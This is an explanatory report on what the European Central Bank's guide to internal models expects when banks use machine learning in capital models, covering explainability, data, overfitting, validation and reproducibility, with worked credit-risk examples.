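# What the European Central Bank expects of machine learning in banks' internal risk models

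## How banks' own models set capital, and how the guidance on machine learning arose

A bank lends money that it mostly owes to others, chiefly its depositors. When borrowers fail to repay, the loss falls first on the bank's own capital, which is mainly its shareholders' money and the profits it has kept. A bank with too little capital can fail after one bad year and leave its creditors unpaid, so EU law sets a minimum, called the own funds requirement, that rises with the riskiness of the bank's loans and trading positions. The binding rules are in the Capital Requirements Regulation (CRR), which the EU adopted in 2013 and overhauled in 2024.

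The CRR gives banks two ways to measure how risky an exposure (a loan or other claim) is. Under the standardised approach, the bank takes a risk weight from the regulation. The bank can instead build an internal model, largely from its own records, but needs its supervisor's approval to use it. Banks use internal models for credit risk (borrowers defaulting), market risk (prices moving against the bank's trading positions) and counterparty credit risk (the other side of a derivative contract defaulting before it has paid). The internal-model approach for credit risk is called the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach.

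The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the euro area's largest banks and decides on their models. It explains how it interprets the CRR's rules on these models in its public ECB guide to internal models ("the guide"). In July 2025 it added section 9, on models that use machine learning, which roughly means complex statistical techniques that learn patterns from large amounts of data.

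A risk-weighted exposure amount is an exposure multiplied by its risk weight, and a bank's basic minimum capital requirement is 8% of the total. In its press release on the revised guide, the ECB (2025) reported that, as of June 2024, the banks it supervises directly used internal models to calculate about 60% of their risk-weighted exposure amounts for credit risk and standardised approaches for the other 40%. Credit risk made up about 83% of the total across all risks, so internal credit models produced roughly half of the total used to set these banks' capital requirements.

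### From a borrower to a capital figure

A bank with 100,000 home loans, for example, first picks its risk drivers, the input variables that help distinguish riskier borrowers from safer ones, such as income, missed payments in the past year, or the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. A model combines the drivers into a score for each borrower. At most banks this model is some form of regression, a formula that gives each driver a fixed weight. The bank then ranks its borrowers by score and divides the ranking into grades, so that borrowers in the same grade carry similar risk. Supervisors call this whole stage risk differentiation.

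The next step, risk quantification, assigns a figure to each grade. The probability of default (PD) is the chance that a borrower in the grade defaults within a year. In its discussion paper on machine learning for IRB models, the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2021), which drafts detailed banking rules for the EU, reviewed the CRR articles that govern this estimate. The bank must use a long-run average of one-year default rates, based on at least five years of data. If 0.8%, 0.9%, 1.6%, 1.0% and 0.7% of the borrowers in a grade defaulted in five successive years, the grade's PD is 1% before the bank adds a margin for uncertainty.

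The loss given default (LGD) is the share of the exposure that the bank loses if the borrower defaults, after it has sold the house and collected what it can. The bank estimates this from its records of past defaults, again over five years or more. The 2024 overhaul ended banks' own LGD models for lending to other banks and to large companies, as the ECB (2025) explained in the questions and answers it published with the guide. The bank also estimates how much the borrower will owe at default. For a credit line, this requires a credit conversion factor, the share of the unused limit that a borrower draws before defaulting.

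The CRR then supplies a formula that the bank cannot alter. For home loans, the capital per euro lent is

LGD × [ N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − PD ]

where N is the cumulative normal distribution, G is its inverse and R is a correlation between borrowers that the CRR fixes at 0.15. The N term is the default rate in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse. Subtracting the PD takes out the losses of an ordinary year, which the bank should cover from its income. On a €200,000 loan with an LGD of 20%, a PD of 1% gives about €4,000 of capital and a PD of 2% gives about €6,250, before any floors and buffers.

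The ranking therefore affects capital even though it contains no percentages. A model that wrongly puts a borrower in the 1% grade instead of the 2% grade cuts the capital behind that loan by more than a third. A grade that fills up with weak borrowers will eventually reveal the mistake through more defaults, but the long-run average default rate takes years to reflect them.

### Permission and inspection

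A bank needs the ECB's permission to start using an internal model and to make a material change to one. The ECB then monitors the model and can send in a team to investigate it. In 2025 it carried out 74 on-site investigations of internal models (ECB, 2026). Banks triggered more than 90% of these by applying for a first approval or a material change.

Since 1 October 2026, a bank may start using a materially changed credit risk model shortly after it submits a complete application, provided that its internal control function credibly confirms that the model meets the rules and that the bank is ready to run it. If the new model lowers risk weights, the ECB applies a floor at 98% of the current risk weights and lifts it only after an on-site investigation. In sensitive cases, the ECB can still insist on investigating before the bank switches models. In other cases, the bank's own control staff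 now do more of the initial checking.

### How the guidance arose

Supervisors were late to address machine learning, partly because banks had kept it out of their capital models. The EBA observed in 2021 that IRB models did not differ materially from those of 15 to 20 years before. It cited a 2019 report by the Institute of International Finance, a trade body, in which banks complained of a "lack of understanding" among supervisors and of uncertainty over whether such models would be approved. Compared with the institute's report from the year before, the 2019 findings showed banks moving machine learning out of regulatory work and into areas such as credit monitoring and debt collection. An article in the trade publication WatersTechnology, *EBA to consult on banks' machine learning use*, also reported claims that national regulators were applying the existing rules unevenly.

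The EBA published its discussion paper on 11 November 2021, with 17 questions, and allowed three months for replies. It asked which parameters and algorithms banks used or planned to use, how often they meant to update their models, and how they would explain the results to senior management. It declined to say which technique might suit which step of an IRB model. Instead, it proposed general principles that everyone responsible for a model should understand it and that better predictions should justify any added complexity.

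The EBA received fourteen responses. Its follow-up report of August 2023, *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023), recorded general agreement with the principles and kept them, with one refinement on how banks should treat model updates.

The ECB's text took another two years. It is section 9 of the ECB's guide to internal models, which began in February 2017 as a manual for the targeted review of internal models, a large project to reduce differences in capital that came from banks' modelling choices rather than from risk. The ECB has revised the guide several times since, and added section 9 in release 4.0, on 28 July 2025. The section takes up about twelve of the guide's more than 360 pages. The ECB presented it as an answer to the industry's requests for clarity. It held two targeted consultations but no public one, and also describes virtual roundtables with banks in the last quarter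 of 2024, after which it made some adjustments.

The section on machine learning was added after the previous revision, release 3.1 of 19 February 2024. The ECB's summary of that release lists climate-related risks, the definition of default, the return to the standardised approach and some points on trading and counterparty risk, but not machine learning.

The only release since came in June 2026, when the ECB (2026) announced that it had removed everything on credit conversion factors from the guide because the EBA is preparing guidelines on them. The announcement mentions no other change to the guide. The new version, 4.1, keeps the expectations on machine learning, according to *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026), a technical note by the consultancy Management Solutions.

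### Where banks said they use machine learning

The 14 responses to the EBA's consultation, three of them confidential, are thin evidence. Six came from individual banks and advisory firms in Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands. The other eight came from associations, whose answers might represent dozens of members or only the few that took an interest, so the responses can't be used to estimate the share of banks using machine learning. The EBA also reported what respondents "use or intend to use", which combines present practice with plans, and it asked readers to treat the conclusions with caution because the field was at an early stage. The consultation closed in February 2022, more than three years before the ECB published section 9.

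Most respondents who used or planned to use machine learning applied it to PD models, and less often to LGD or other parameters. Within PD models, they used it mainly to rank borrowers and used older methods for quantification. The EBA had already argued that quantification does not need complex techniques. One respondent added that a bank can build a ranking from a few years of data, but calculating long-run averages takes a longer history than new data sources yet have.

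Respondents described fairly modest uses. Some named random forests and gradient boosting, two methods that combine many decision trees, as tools for choosing risk drivers from a long list of candidates. Others mentioned using text mining to turn documents into model inputs, or filling gaps in the data. The respondents agreed with the EBA that the techniques help most where the existing ranking has performed poorly, especially where the link between a driver and default is not a straight line. For example, default risk might barely change as a borrower's debt rises to some level, then climb steeply. Very few banks used unstructured data such as text.

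Some respondents used machine learning for challenger models, which a bank's validators build to test the approved model. Challengers are a fairly safe place to experiment because they don't produce capital figures. Only a few respondents mentioned using machine learning to value collateral, meaning to estimate property prices. Supervisors in several countries thought this use was more common than the responses suggested. They knew of projects that had already reached implementation, including one handled by an outside provider. If they were right, the consultation may have undercounted other uses too.

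In 2021, the EBA gave one example of machine learning inside an approved capital model among the uses it considered compliant with the CRR. A traditional PD model assigns the grade, and a separate module then reads text about the borrower and can adjust the grade up or down. The EBA did not name any bank using this approach. It treated the use of machine learning for the main ranking model only as a future possibility.

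Banks have used machine learning much more widely for purposes other than calculating capital. The EBA listed the main areas as fraud detection, anti-money-laundering checks and payment monitoring. Within credit risk, banks used machine learning mostly to decide whether to grant a loan.

### What binds a bank and what does not

The CRR binds banks directly, as do the delegated regulations that the European Commission adopts under it. One of these regulations sets out how supervisors assess IRB models. The CRR also binds the ECB, which must grant permission to a bank that meets the requirements and has no general discretion to reject a compliant model because of the technique it uses.

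The guide creates no obligations of its own. The ECB (2025) says in the foreword that the guide sets out how it understands the rules and intends to apply them, and should not be read as going beyond existing law. The guide is also meant to help the ECB's own supervisory teams treat banks consistently. Some passages are labelled "best practice", which means a course of action that the ECB considers a prudent way to ensure compliance. Banks that comply in another way do not have to follow it.

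The EBA's principles carry even less weight. Its 2021 paper opens with a disclaimer that its views are preliminary and will not bind the EBA when it writes future guidance. The EBA softened some of the wording when it reissued the principles in 2023, for example by changing "institutions should avoid" a list of complex choices to "institutions are recommended to avoid" them. EU law requires banks and supervisors to make every effort to comply with formal EBA guidelines, but neither document is one.

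The texts also differ in scope. Both EBA documents cover only IRB models, but for banks across the EU. The guide is for the banks that the ECB supervises directly, and section 9 applies by default to all their internal models for capital, whatever the type of risk. However, the ECB acknowledges that it drafted the principles mainly from the standpoint of credit risk and added material on market and counterparty credit risk "where possible". It usually cites the legal basis for credit risk, cites that for the other two more selectively, and considers some of the expectations relevant only to credit risk. A bank therefore gets less guidance on a machine learning model for its trading book than on one for credit risk.

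The ECB reviewed about 130 of its guides, letters, reports and methodologies and discontinued around 40. In June 2026 it restated that the expectations in the rest are non-binding. Frank Elderson, the vice-chair of its Supervisory Board, wrote in *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision* (2026) that a departure from a guide "should not, in itself, trigger supervisory reaction". He added that supervisors who have a concern should discuss the underlying risk and whether the bank's arrangements are sound in its circumstances, and should explain how their view connects to the law. *Supervisory policy documents*, a page on the ECB's website, describes the expectations in guides as a starting point for dialogue.

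This probably changes less for internal models than it would elsewhere. A bank that departs from a guide on governance, for example, can carry on until a supervisor objects, but a bank that wants to use a new capital model needs permission from the same authority whose reading of the CRR it has chosen not to follow. The EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the CRR means, but getting a model approved through litigation takes a long time.

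The bank's realistic course is to show that its own method satisfies the CRR article behind the expectation. *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* (Huertas, Weiss and Schmidt, 2026), a client note from the law firm PwC Legal, advises banks to keep a short written explanation of each departure. The explanation should identify the legal requirement and its purpose, describe what the bank does instead and why that suits its business, give evidence that the alternative works, and record who approved it. The ECB has not prescribed such an explanation, but it fits the questions Elderson expects supervisors to ask. The lawyers add that a bank will not settle a supervisor's concern just by pointing out that the guide is non-binding.

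## What counts as machine learning, and how its results must be explained

The ECB accepts that machine learning has no uniform definition, because the techniques vary widely and overlap with traditional statistics. Section 9 therefore uses a working definition, which covers models that have many parameters (numbers set during training, such as the weight on a borrower's income), can represent highly non-linear functions and/or may need large amounts of data. The ECB adds that these techniques are highly complex and hard to explain, and it excludes linear and logistic regressions from the definition.

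The EBA's *Discussion Paper on Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2021) adopted nearly the same definition. It began with an international standard under which any algorithm that learns from existing data to predict outcomes is machine learning, even linear regression. It then reserved the term for more complex models, as people in finance usually do. The European Association of Co-operative Banks (EACB, 2022) welcomed the exclusion of regression.

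### Cases near the line

The EBA warned that no clear-cut line separates simple from advanced models, and illustrated this with a decision tree. A decision tree sorts borrowers by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they missed a payment last year. A tree of depth two sorts each borrower by two questions, so it can give at most four different predictions and use at most three risk drivers. Increasing the depth to ten, with no other change to the settings, raises these limits to 1,024 predictions and 1,023 drivers. The ECB does not say at what depth a tree becomes machine learning.

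Regression can grow in the same way. A bank with 20 risk drivers can add every product of two or three of them, including squares and cubes, which gives 1,770 terms, each with its own weight. The result has many parameters and can fit very irregular curves, but it is still a regression, so the ECB's wording excludes it.

A bank might use a random forest to pick 12 risk drivers out of 400 and then fit an ordinary logistic regression to those 12. Although the final formula is easy to read, the model probably falls within section 9, because the section applies to internal models "making use of" machine learning and the ECB lists data preparation among the possible uses. The expectations would probably be light. The bank would have to show how the forest selected the 12 drivers and why they make economic sense, but it would hardly need special tools to explain the regression's output.

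The text-reading module in the EBA's 2021 example is easier to classify, since the ECB mentions text as a kind of data that some machine learning techniques handle well. An industry association described an existing module to the EBA in its *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models*. It is a machine learning sub-model that assesses the text of annual reports within a rating method for large companies. The EBA recommends applying its principles only to the module. If the text moves a company from grade 4 to grade 5, the bank has to explain that move, while the regression that produced grade 4 remains an ordinary model. The EBA also advises against using text where conventional data predict about as well.

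### Proportionality and the complexity assessment

Whether a model counts as machine learning matters less than these cases suggest, because the ECB expects banks to assess the complexity of all their internal models regularly and identify the highly complex ones, whatever technique they use. The 1,770-term regression would therefore be assessed too. The assessment looks mainly at the mathematical method, the number and types of risk drivers in the data, and the role of machine learning in the model. A model is considered more complex if machine learning is central to it rather than only supporting it, and if more of the process is automated. Banks should then apply section 9 in proportion to the model's complexity.

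BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, and the Bundesbank (2022) had already decided against a general definition. They look at how strongly a method shows the characteristics of machine learning, which they group under method, data and use of the output, and adjust the intensity of their inspections accordingly.

Under the guide, using machine learning also raises a model's score for materiality, meaning its importance among the bank's models. (Whether a change to a model is material, and so needs approval, is a separate question.) A model that uses machine learning is therefore more likely to count as material than an otherwise identical model that does not. For material models, the ECB expects more reporting to management and more demanding validation.

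The German Banking Industry Committee (GBIC), which represents the country's banking associations, told the EBA that machine learning algorithms and their data are "not per se more complex" than traditional ones, and that complexity always depends on the application. The ECB's approach partly addresses this objection. Its definition covers only techniques that are complex and hard to explain, and the ECB considers what the technique does in the model when assessing it. But it also treats the use of machine learning as a reason in itself for a higher complexity score. If a bank labels a shallow decision tree machine learning, that label counts towards a higher score, while a sprawling regression avoids this. The objection still stands on that point, although a sensible assessment of the method and data should correct most of the difference.

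### When a gain justifies the complexity

In paragraph 60 of the guide, the ECB asks banks to justify the complexity of their models and to avoid unnecessary complexity. This means weighing the complexity of the technique against the gain in performance and any help the model gives the bank in meeting its objectives, making decisions efficiently and steering its risks. The ECB sets no minimum for the gain in performance.

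The EBA's wording is narrower and appears stricter. The EBA recommends avoiding complexity unless "a significant improvement in the predictive capacities" justifies it. A model that predicted no better than a regression but halved the time needed to rate a company could pass the ECB's test but fail the EBA's. The EBA does not define "significant" either, so the bank has to propose and defend a threshold in both cases.

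How much accuracy a complex model gains depends heavily on the simpler model it is compared with. *A Method for Evaluating the Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested four techniques on bond defaults using the AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Among these techniques, logistic regression scored 0.64, a single decision tree 0.94 and a random forest 0.99. The forest gains 0.35 over the regression but only about 0.05 over the tree, and a bank would have to justify the forest against the best simpler model. A score of 0.99 is also so high that a validator should check whether information about the outcome had leaked into the inputs.

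Research papers tend to report larger gains than banks do. *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) found that random forests and two forms of gradient boosting consistently beat logistic regression and single decision trees. But another *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models*, also submitted to the EBA on behalf of several banks, said that pure machine learning models had brought limited gains and that many banks had held back from using them for this reason. Banks have refined their regressions over many years, so these may be harder to beat than the regressions in academic tests.

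Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) measured how much complexity a model needs to keep its performance in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*. They trained XGBoost, a popular form of gradient boosting, on loans from Lending Club, an American online lender, using all the available inputs. They then ranked the inputs by importance, kept the top 10 and trained two simpler, readable models on those. The simpler models performed about as well with 88.5% fewer inputs, which implies that the original had about 87. On this dataset, a bank could not have justified the full XGBoost model under paragraph 60 on performance alone. However, the result comes from one lender's consumer loans and is weak evidence about mortgages or loans to large companies.

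The test can also favour machine learning. The French Banking Federation's *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models* mentions a bank that was considering a random forest for its "cure score", which estimates whether a borrower in default will recover. Logistic regression and single decision trees had both performed poorly for this score.

The ECB's list of benefits does not include lower capital requirements. Schwartz and colleagues cite estimates by Alonso and Carbó that better prediction could cut these requirements by 12.4% to 17%, but under paragraph 60 a bank would still have to point to better risk measurement or better decisions.

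### The explanations that follow from the CRR

The ECB bases its expectations on explanation on several CRR articles, none of which mentions machine learning. Article 171 requires documentation that lets third parties understand why a bank assigned a loan to its grade, repeat the assignment and judge whether it was appropriate. Article 174 requires a model's inputs to form a reasonable and effective basis for its predictions, and Article 175 requires the bank to document why it chose its rating criteria. Under Article 179, estimates must be "plausible and intuitive" and be based on the material drivers of risk.

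A regression is mostly easy to explain. If the weight on missed payments is positive, more missed payments mean a higher probability of default (PD), which an expert can confirm makes sense. In a model of several hundred decision trees, the predicted PD might rise, dip and rise again as a borrower's debt increases. The dip may be noise, or it may reflect wealthy borrowers who take out large loans and repay them. The ECB expects the bank to establish an economic rationale for the model and its drivers with the help of experts from the business, so each extra driver gives the bank more to justify.

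Where the link between inputs and output is not straightforward, the ECB expects banks to use explainability techniques that provide two views. The first shows how much each risk driver contributes across all predictions and how the output changes as that driver changes. The second shows how much each key driver contributes to a single prediction. Some common tools provide only part of this. Schwartz and colleagues point out that XGBoost's built-in importance scores rank the drivers but do not show whether a higher value of a driver raises or lowers the predicted risk.

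The resulting explanations must be at least "robust, accurate and actionable". The ECB defines only "actionable", which means that the person who receives the explanation can use it to take the action their job requires, such as correcting a rating. The ECB therefore also expects different depths of explanation for different staff. A credit officer needs the reasons behind one company's grade, while a developer needs to see how drivers interact across the whole portfolio. Under Article 189 of the CRR, senior managers need a general understanding of the rating system and a detailed grasp of the reports about it, which they can have without reading code. The association that described the text-reading module had asked the EBA to confirm that such layered explanations would comply with the CRR. The guide now nearly confirms this, provided that everyone also learns how complex the underlying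 model is.

Banks must document the weaknesses of their explanation tools, particularly where the tool is itself a model. LIME, for example, explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to similar cases. The ECB also expects validators, the staff who check models independently of the developers, to review at least once a year whether the tools are still suitable. A tool can become misleading even if the rating model stays the same. Many tools explain a borrower's PD by comparing it with the average. If the average rises from 2% to 3%, the gap to be explained for a borrower whose PD stays at 11% falls from 9 percentage points to 8, so the listed reasons add up to less even though the borrower has not changed.

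The EBA's 2023 report lists the measures banks preferred: Shapley values (40%), better reporting and documentation (28%), graphical tools (20%) and sensitivity analysis (8%), which changes an input and observes the effect. The EBA presents these as shares of respondents, but 40% of 14 respondents is 5.6, which is not a whole number. The figures would fit shares of 25 mentions, 10 of them for Shapley values.

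### What a Shapley value shows and hides

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. In a credit model, they divide the gap between one borrower's prediction and the average prediction among the risk drivers. For driver j, the value is

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ f(S with j) − f(S) ]

where d is the number of drivers, the sum runs over every set S of drivers that leaves out j, |S| is the number of drivers in the set, and f(S) is the prediction based on that set alone. In effect, the calculation reveals the drivers one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what j adds.

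Suppose a model's average predicted PD is 2%. One company has high leverage (a lot of debt relative to its size) and a record of late payments. The model predicts a PD of 4% from the leverage alone, 5% from the late payments alone, and 11% from both.

| Order | Leverage adds | Late payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage first | 2 points (2% to 4%) | 7 points (4% to 11%) |
| Late payments first | 6 points (5% to 11%) | 3 points (2% to 5%) |
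| Average: the Shapley value | 4 points | 5 points |

The values of 4 and 5 add up to the 9-point gap. On their own, leverage adds 2 points and late payments add 3. The other 4 points arise only when both are present, and the method splits them equally. The value of 4 for leverage therefore does not show that leverage adds 2 points by itself and 6 alongside late payments.

This matters when someone acts on the explanation. A credit officer might discover that the payment record is unreliable and want to disregard it. Subtracting the 5 points for late payments suggests a PD of 6%, but the model gives 4% when only the leverage is known. In a different model, where leverage alone gave 6% and late payments alone gave 7%, the Shapley values would again be 4 and 5. The officer's 6% would be correct for that model, so the same explanation can fit two models that behave differently.

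Ordinary regression also has this effect. In a logistic regression, each driver multiplies the odds of default. If leverage raises a borrower's probability of default from 2% to 4%, and late payments raise it from 2% to 5%, both together raise it to about 9.7%, well above the 7% that simple addition would give. But anyone can check this interaction in the regression formula, whereas the bank has to search for it in a large set of decision trees.

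Correlated drivers cause a further problem. To calculate a PD from leverage alone, the tool must fill in the missing payment record. It can draw on the records of all borrowers or only on those of highly leveraged ones, who may pay late more often. Suppose the second method raises the single-driver predictions to 8% for leverage and 7% for late payments. The Shapley values become 5 for leverage and 4 for late payments, so leverage becomes the main reason for the rating. Both calculations are correct, but a bank that reports one without saying how it treated the missing record has not documented the limits of its tool. Each new driver also doubles the number of sets, so exact calculation becomes impractical with many drivers and software often has to approximate.

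Shapley values supply the second view the ECB asks for, the contribution of key drivers to a single prediction, but they are weak evidence for much of the rest of what it asks for. A third party cannot use them to repeat a grade assignment, which requires the model and its data. They may not be robust if the ranking of reasons depends on a technical choice, and in the leverage example they would mislead the credit officer. The EBA noted in 2021 that each technique gives only a partial understanding of a model. The banks that reported limited gains from machine learning went further, saying that these methods can expose an implausible model but cannot sufficiently explain one, because the models usually do not capture causes.

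A bank that relied on Shapley values alone would probably not meet the ECB's expectations. It would have a better case if it also charted how the PD responds to each driver, checked important pairs of drivers for interactions, and tested whether the explanations hold when it retrains the model on a different sample.

### Models that are readable by design

A bank can avoid part of the problem by choosing a model that needs less explaining. Fabbretti et al. (2026), in *Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models*, note that researchers usually distinguish interpretability, which is transparency built into a model, from explainability, which comes from tools applied afterwards. Schwartz and colleagues argue that such tools do not make a complex model light or transparent enough for the IRB approach. Their view is stricter than the ECB's, since the guide expressly allows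 banks to use these tools to support their estimates.

One of the two readable models tested is the explainable boosting machine. It learns a separate curve for each risk driver and adds the curves together, so a bank can print every curve and show it to a credit expert. It can also include terms for pairs of drivers, so an interaction between leverage and late payments would have its own chart. The other model is penalised logistic tree regression. It uses very small decision trees to create yes-or-no inputs, such as "debt above this threshold", and feeds them into a logistic regression along with the original drivers. Ten drivers could produce 65 inputs if each pair contributed one, so the model uses a penalty to limit the weights.

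Both models are borderline cases under the ECB's definition. The boosting machine can require thousands of rounds of training and produces non-linear curves, but its results are not especially hard to explain. The tree regression is formally a logistic regression, which the ECB excludes, although trees build many of its inputs. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) describes a third design, which keeps the regression and adds a separate non-linear correction. The correction's weight varies with how uncertain the regression's prediction is for each borrower. Because the correction is separate, a reviewer can see how much it changed each score. The ECB would probably treat the correction much like the text-reading module, as a machine learning component attached to a traditional model.

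Banks can also restrict a complex model with a monotonicity constraint, which prevents the predicted PD from falling as, say, missed payments increase. This rules out the most obviously counterintuitive results. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025), a benchmark of constrained gradient boosting on several credit datasets, notes that constraints have sometimes improved performance rather than reduced it, particularly in small samples, by limiting overfitting, but describes the earlier evidence as anecdotal. A constraint guarantees the direction of an effect for every borrower, which no explanation of individual predictions can do, although it does not make several hundred trees readable.

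## Data, overfitting, validation and audit

A bank can explain a model well and still get wrong figures from it if the data were poor or the model fitted them too closely. Most of the ECB's expectations on these points extend checks that banks already had to make for every internal model.

### Judging the data

For all internal models, the ECB expects sound governance and security of the input data. Where staff use their judgement to decide whether a borrower is in default, the bank also has to check that different people decide consistently. The CRR requires banks to vet their data for accuracy, completeness and appropriateness, and to use data that represent the borrowers they will rate. A separate ECB guide on risk data covers data governance in detail. In June 2026, the ECB announced a revised version for the fourth quarter of that year.

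For machine learning, the ECB also asks banks in paragraph 50 of Section 9 to set standards for judging whether the types, amounts and sources of data suit the particular technique. These standards, which the ECB labels only as best practice, should follow common practice or research in good peer-reviewed journals. A dataset large enough for a regression with 12 weights may be far too small for a neural network with thousands, so a bank can't apply the same rule to every model.

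Under paragraph 51, banks should carry out an additional exploratory analysis of the data to understand their formats, the treatment of missing values and possible sources of bias. Suppose a bank records missing incomes as zero. A decision tree can then put borrowers without a recorded income in a separate group. If branch staff mostly skipped the question for long-standing customers, who rarely default, everyone in that group gets a good score. The model would do well on past data, but it would also give that good score to online applicants who leave the field blank. Bias can also arise because a bank knows how the applicants it accepted repaid their loans, but not how those it rejected would have done.

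The standards in paragraph 50 also cover synthetic data (artificially generated records). A bank with 10,000 mortgages and only 200 defaults might generate 1,800 artificial defaulters to give the model more cases to learn from. The share of defaults in the data would rise from 2% to about 17%. The extra cases might improve the ranking, but the bank could not base a PD on the 17%, because PDs have to come from real default rates.

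The ECB gives text documents, social media interactions and video recordings as examples of unstructured data. The EBA is more restrictive because it prefers conventional data when they predict about as well as unstructured data. The ECB's paragraphs on data state no such preference, although a bank that added text for no gain would go against the expectation to avoid unnecessary complexity. For consumer lending, the EBA noted in 2023 that the draft EU directive on consumer credit prohibited the use of data from social networks to assess whether a consumer can repay.

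The few banks that work with unstructured data have to store it, check its quality and show that it represents their borrowers. An industry association argued in its *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models* that banks can clean such data until it meets the existing quality requirements and then test it periodically. For data bought from outside, the EBA recommends measuring the model's performance on the bank's own customers alone. It also warns against feeding the score from one machine learning model into another, because this can create feedback loops.

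For new kinds of data, the CRR's five-year minimum history may be the harder obstacle. Suppose a bank began storing the text of customers' payment messages in 2024 and used them to build a model for ranking borrowers in 2026. To calculate a grade's default rate for 2021, the bank has to know which of its 2021 borrowers the model would have put in that grade. It can't run the model on those borrowers because it has no messages from 2021. Even if the model ranks borrowers well, the bank has only two or three annual default rates to average.

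In 2021 the EBA feared that EU data protection law, which limits how long firms may keep personal data, would make a five-year data history harder to assemble. It reported in 2023 that most banks and associations that replied did not see this as a problem, because they read the CRR's requirements as a valid reason to keep the data.

### Overfitting and separate samples

A decision tree of depth ten can sort borrowers into as many as 1,024 groups. With 10,000 mortgages spread across that many groups, the average group has fewer than ten, and with only 200 defaults, most groups have none. The tree predicts a default rate of 0% for those groups and 10% for a group of ten in which one borrower happened to default. Much of this pattern is chance and won't recur among new borrowers, a problem called overfitting. A tree of depth one has the opposite problem, underfitting, because it splits borrowers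 on a single question and leaves out most of what distinguishes them.

The depth of a decision tree is a hyperparameter, a setting that the developer fixes before training. Others include the smallest number of borrowers allowed in a group and the number of trees in a boosted model. In paragraph 57, the ECB expects banks to identify all relevant hyperparameters and to choose their values by how well the model generalises, meaning how well it predicts for borrowers it was not trained on. A bank that chooses them another way must justify doing so. The data used to measure generalisation must be independent of the training data.

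The EBA explained in 2021 that a bank needs three samples if it sets the hyperparameters from data. It fits the model on a training sample, compares settings on a validation sample and measures the final performance on a test sample. (The developers use the validation sample, not the bank's validators.) The third sample is necessary because the choice of settings can also overfit. If a developer tries 200 combinations on the same 2,000 mortgages and keeps the best, its score is probably partly due to luck. Only data not used in the choice give a fair result. Paragraph 57 mentions only independence from the training data, but in a footnote on validation the ECB adds that validators' test data should also be independent of the data used to set the hyperparameters.

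Splitting the data leaves few defaults in each part when defaults are rare, as they are among large companies. The industry association mentioned this as one reason why banks had made little use of machine learning for such companies. If a portfolio has 60 defaults and the bank splits them 60:20:20, it trains the model on 36 and tests it on 12, which is too few to tell a good model from a mediocre one. Banks can reduce this problem with cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. Several respondents to the EBA named this technique.

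One respondent told the EBA that a standardised development process would make machine learning less effective, because the best method varies from case to case. The ECB expects a justified method, based on statistical criteria where appropriate, rather than a uniform process. The CRR already required banks to test any statistical model on data from outside the development sample and from other periods, so the main addition in paragraph 57 is the explicit treatment of hyperparameters.

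### How reused data distort the PDs

Paragraph 58 covers a less obvious problem with reusing training data. After training a ranking model, banks commonly use the same records to form the grades and calculate a PD for each. This does little harm with a regression that has a dozen weights, but a machine learning model may have partly memorised which borrowers in the training data defaulted. If so, it gives those borrowers worse scores than it would give similar new ones, and gives better scores to those who repaid. The ECB explains in a footnote that the PDs can then be too low for borrowers who look safe and too high for those who look risky.

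An invented example shows the effect on capital. A bank trains a model on 10,000 mortgages, 200 of which defaulted within a year, and divides the mortgages into two grades of equal size. The model separates good risks from bad ones less sharply on new borrowers. The capital per euro lent, K, comes from the CRR's formula for home loans, with an LGD of 20%.

For a PD of 1%, the formula gives a default rate of 11.03% in a one-in-a-thousand bad year. Subtracting the PD and multiplying by the LGD gives a K of 2.01%.

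| | Safer grade | Riskier grade | Whole portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Defaults in the training data | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| PD from the training data | 0.4% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| K from that PD | 1.06% | 4.42% | 2.74% |
| Defaults among 10,000 new borrowers | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| True PD | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| K from the true PD | 2.01% | 3.98% | 2.99% |

If all the loans are the same size, the bank holds about 8.5% too little capital, even though it predicts the total number of defaults exactly. On mortgages of €200,000 each, it would hold about €55 million instead of €60 million. K is 0.94 percentage points too low for the safer grade but only 0.43 points too high for the riskier one, because K rises more steeply at low PDs than at higher ones. The curve has this shape at every realistic PD, so moving the PDs of two equal grades further apart around the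 same average always lowers total capital, by an amount that depends on how badly the model overfits.

A check on total defaults would not reveal the error, since the bank expected 200 and got 200, but a check by grade would, because the safer grade has 50 defaults instead of 20. The CRR requires banks to compare expected and actual defaults for each grade at least once a year, so validators should notice the problem after the first year of use, though by then the bank will have held too little capital for a year.

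The ECB expects banks to assess and address this bias but does not prescribe a method. A bank could set aside 30% of the mortgages and calculate the PDs on those alone. The safer grade would then contain 1,500 loans and about 15 defaults, so chance alone could easily move its measured PD between 0.5% and 1.5%. The bank would therefore need a larger margin for uncertainty. Alternatively, the bank could use cross-validation, scoring each borrower with a version of the model trained without that borrower. This keeps all 200 defaults, but the versions used to set the PDs differ slightly from the final model.

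### Repeating what the model did

A qualified outsider should be able to repeat the development of any internal model from its documentation. For a regression, the outsider needs the data, the list of drivers and the estimation method. Many machine learning techniques also use random numbers. A random forest, for example, trains each tree on a random selection of borrowers, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. The ECB therefore expects banks to document the hyperparameters and store the seeds, the starting values from which a computer generates random numbers (paragraph 59).

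In some cases the bank should also store the order of the records. A seed might lead the program to pick rows 17, 988 and 4,302, but if someone has since re-sorted the file, those rows will contain different borrowers. Order also matters for techniques that process the data in small batches.

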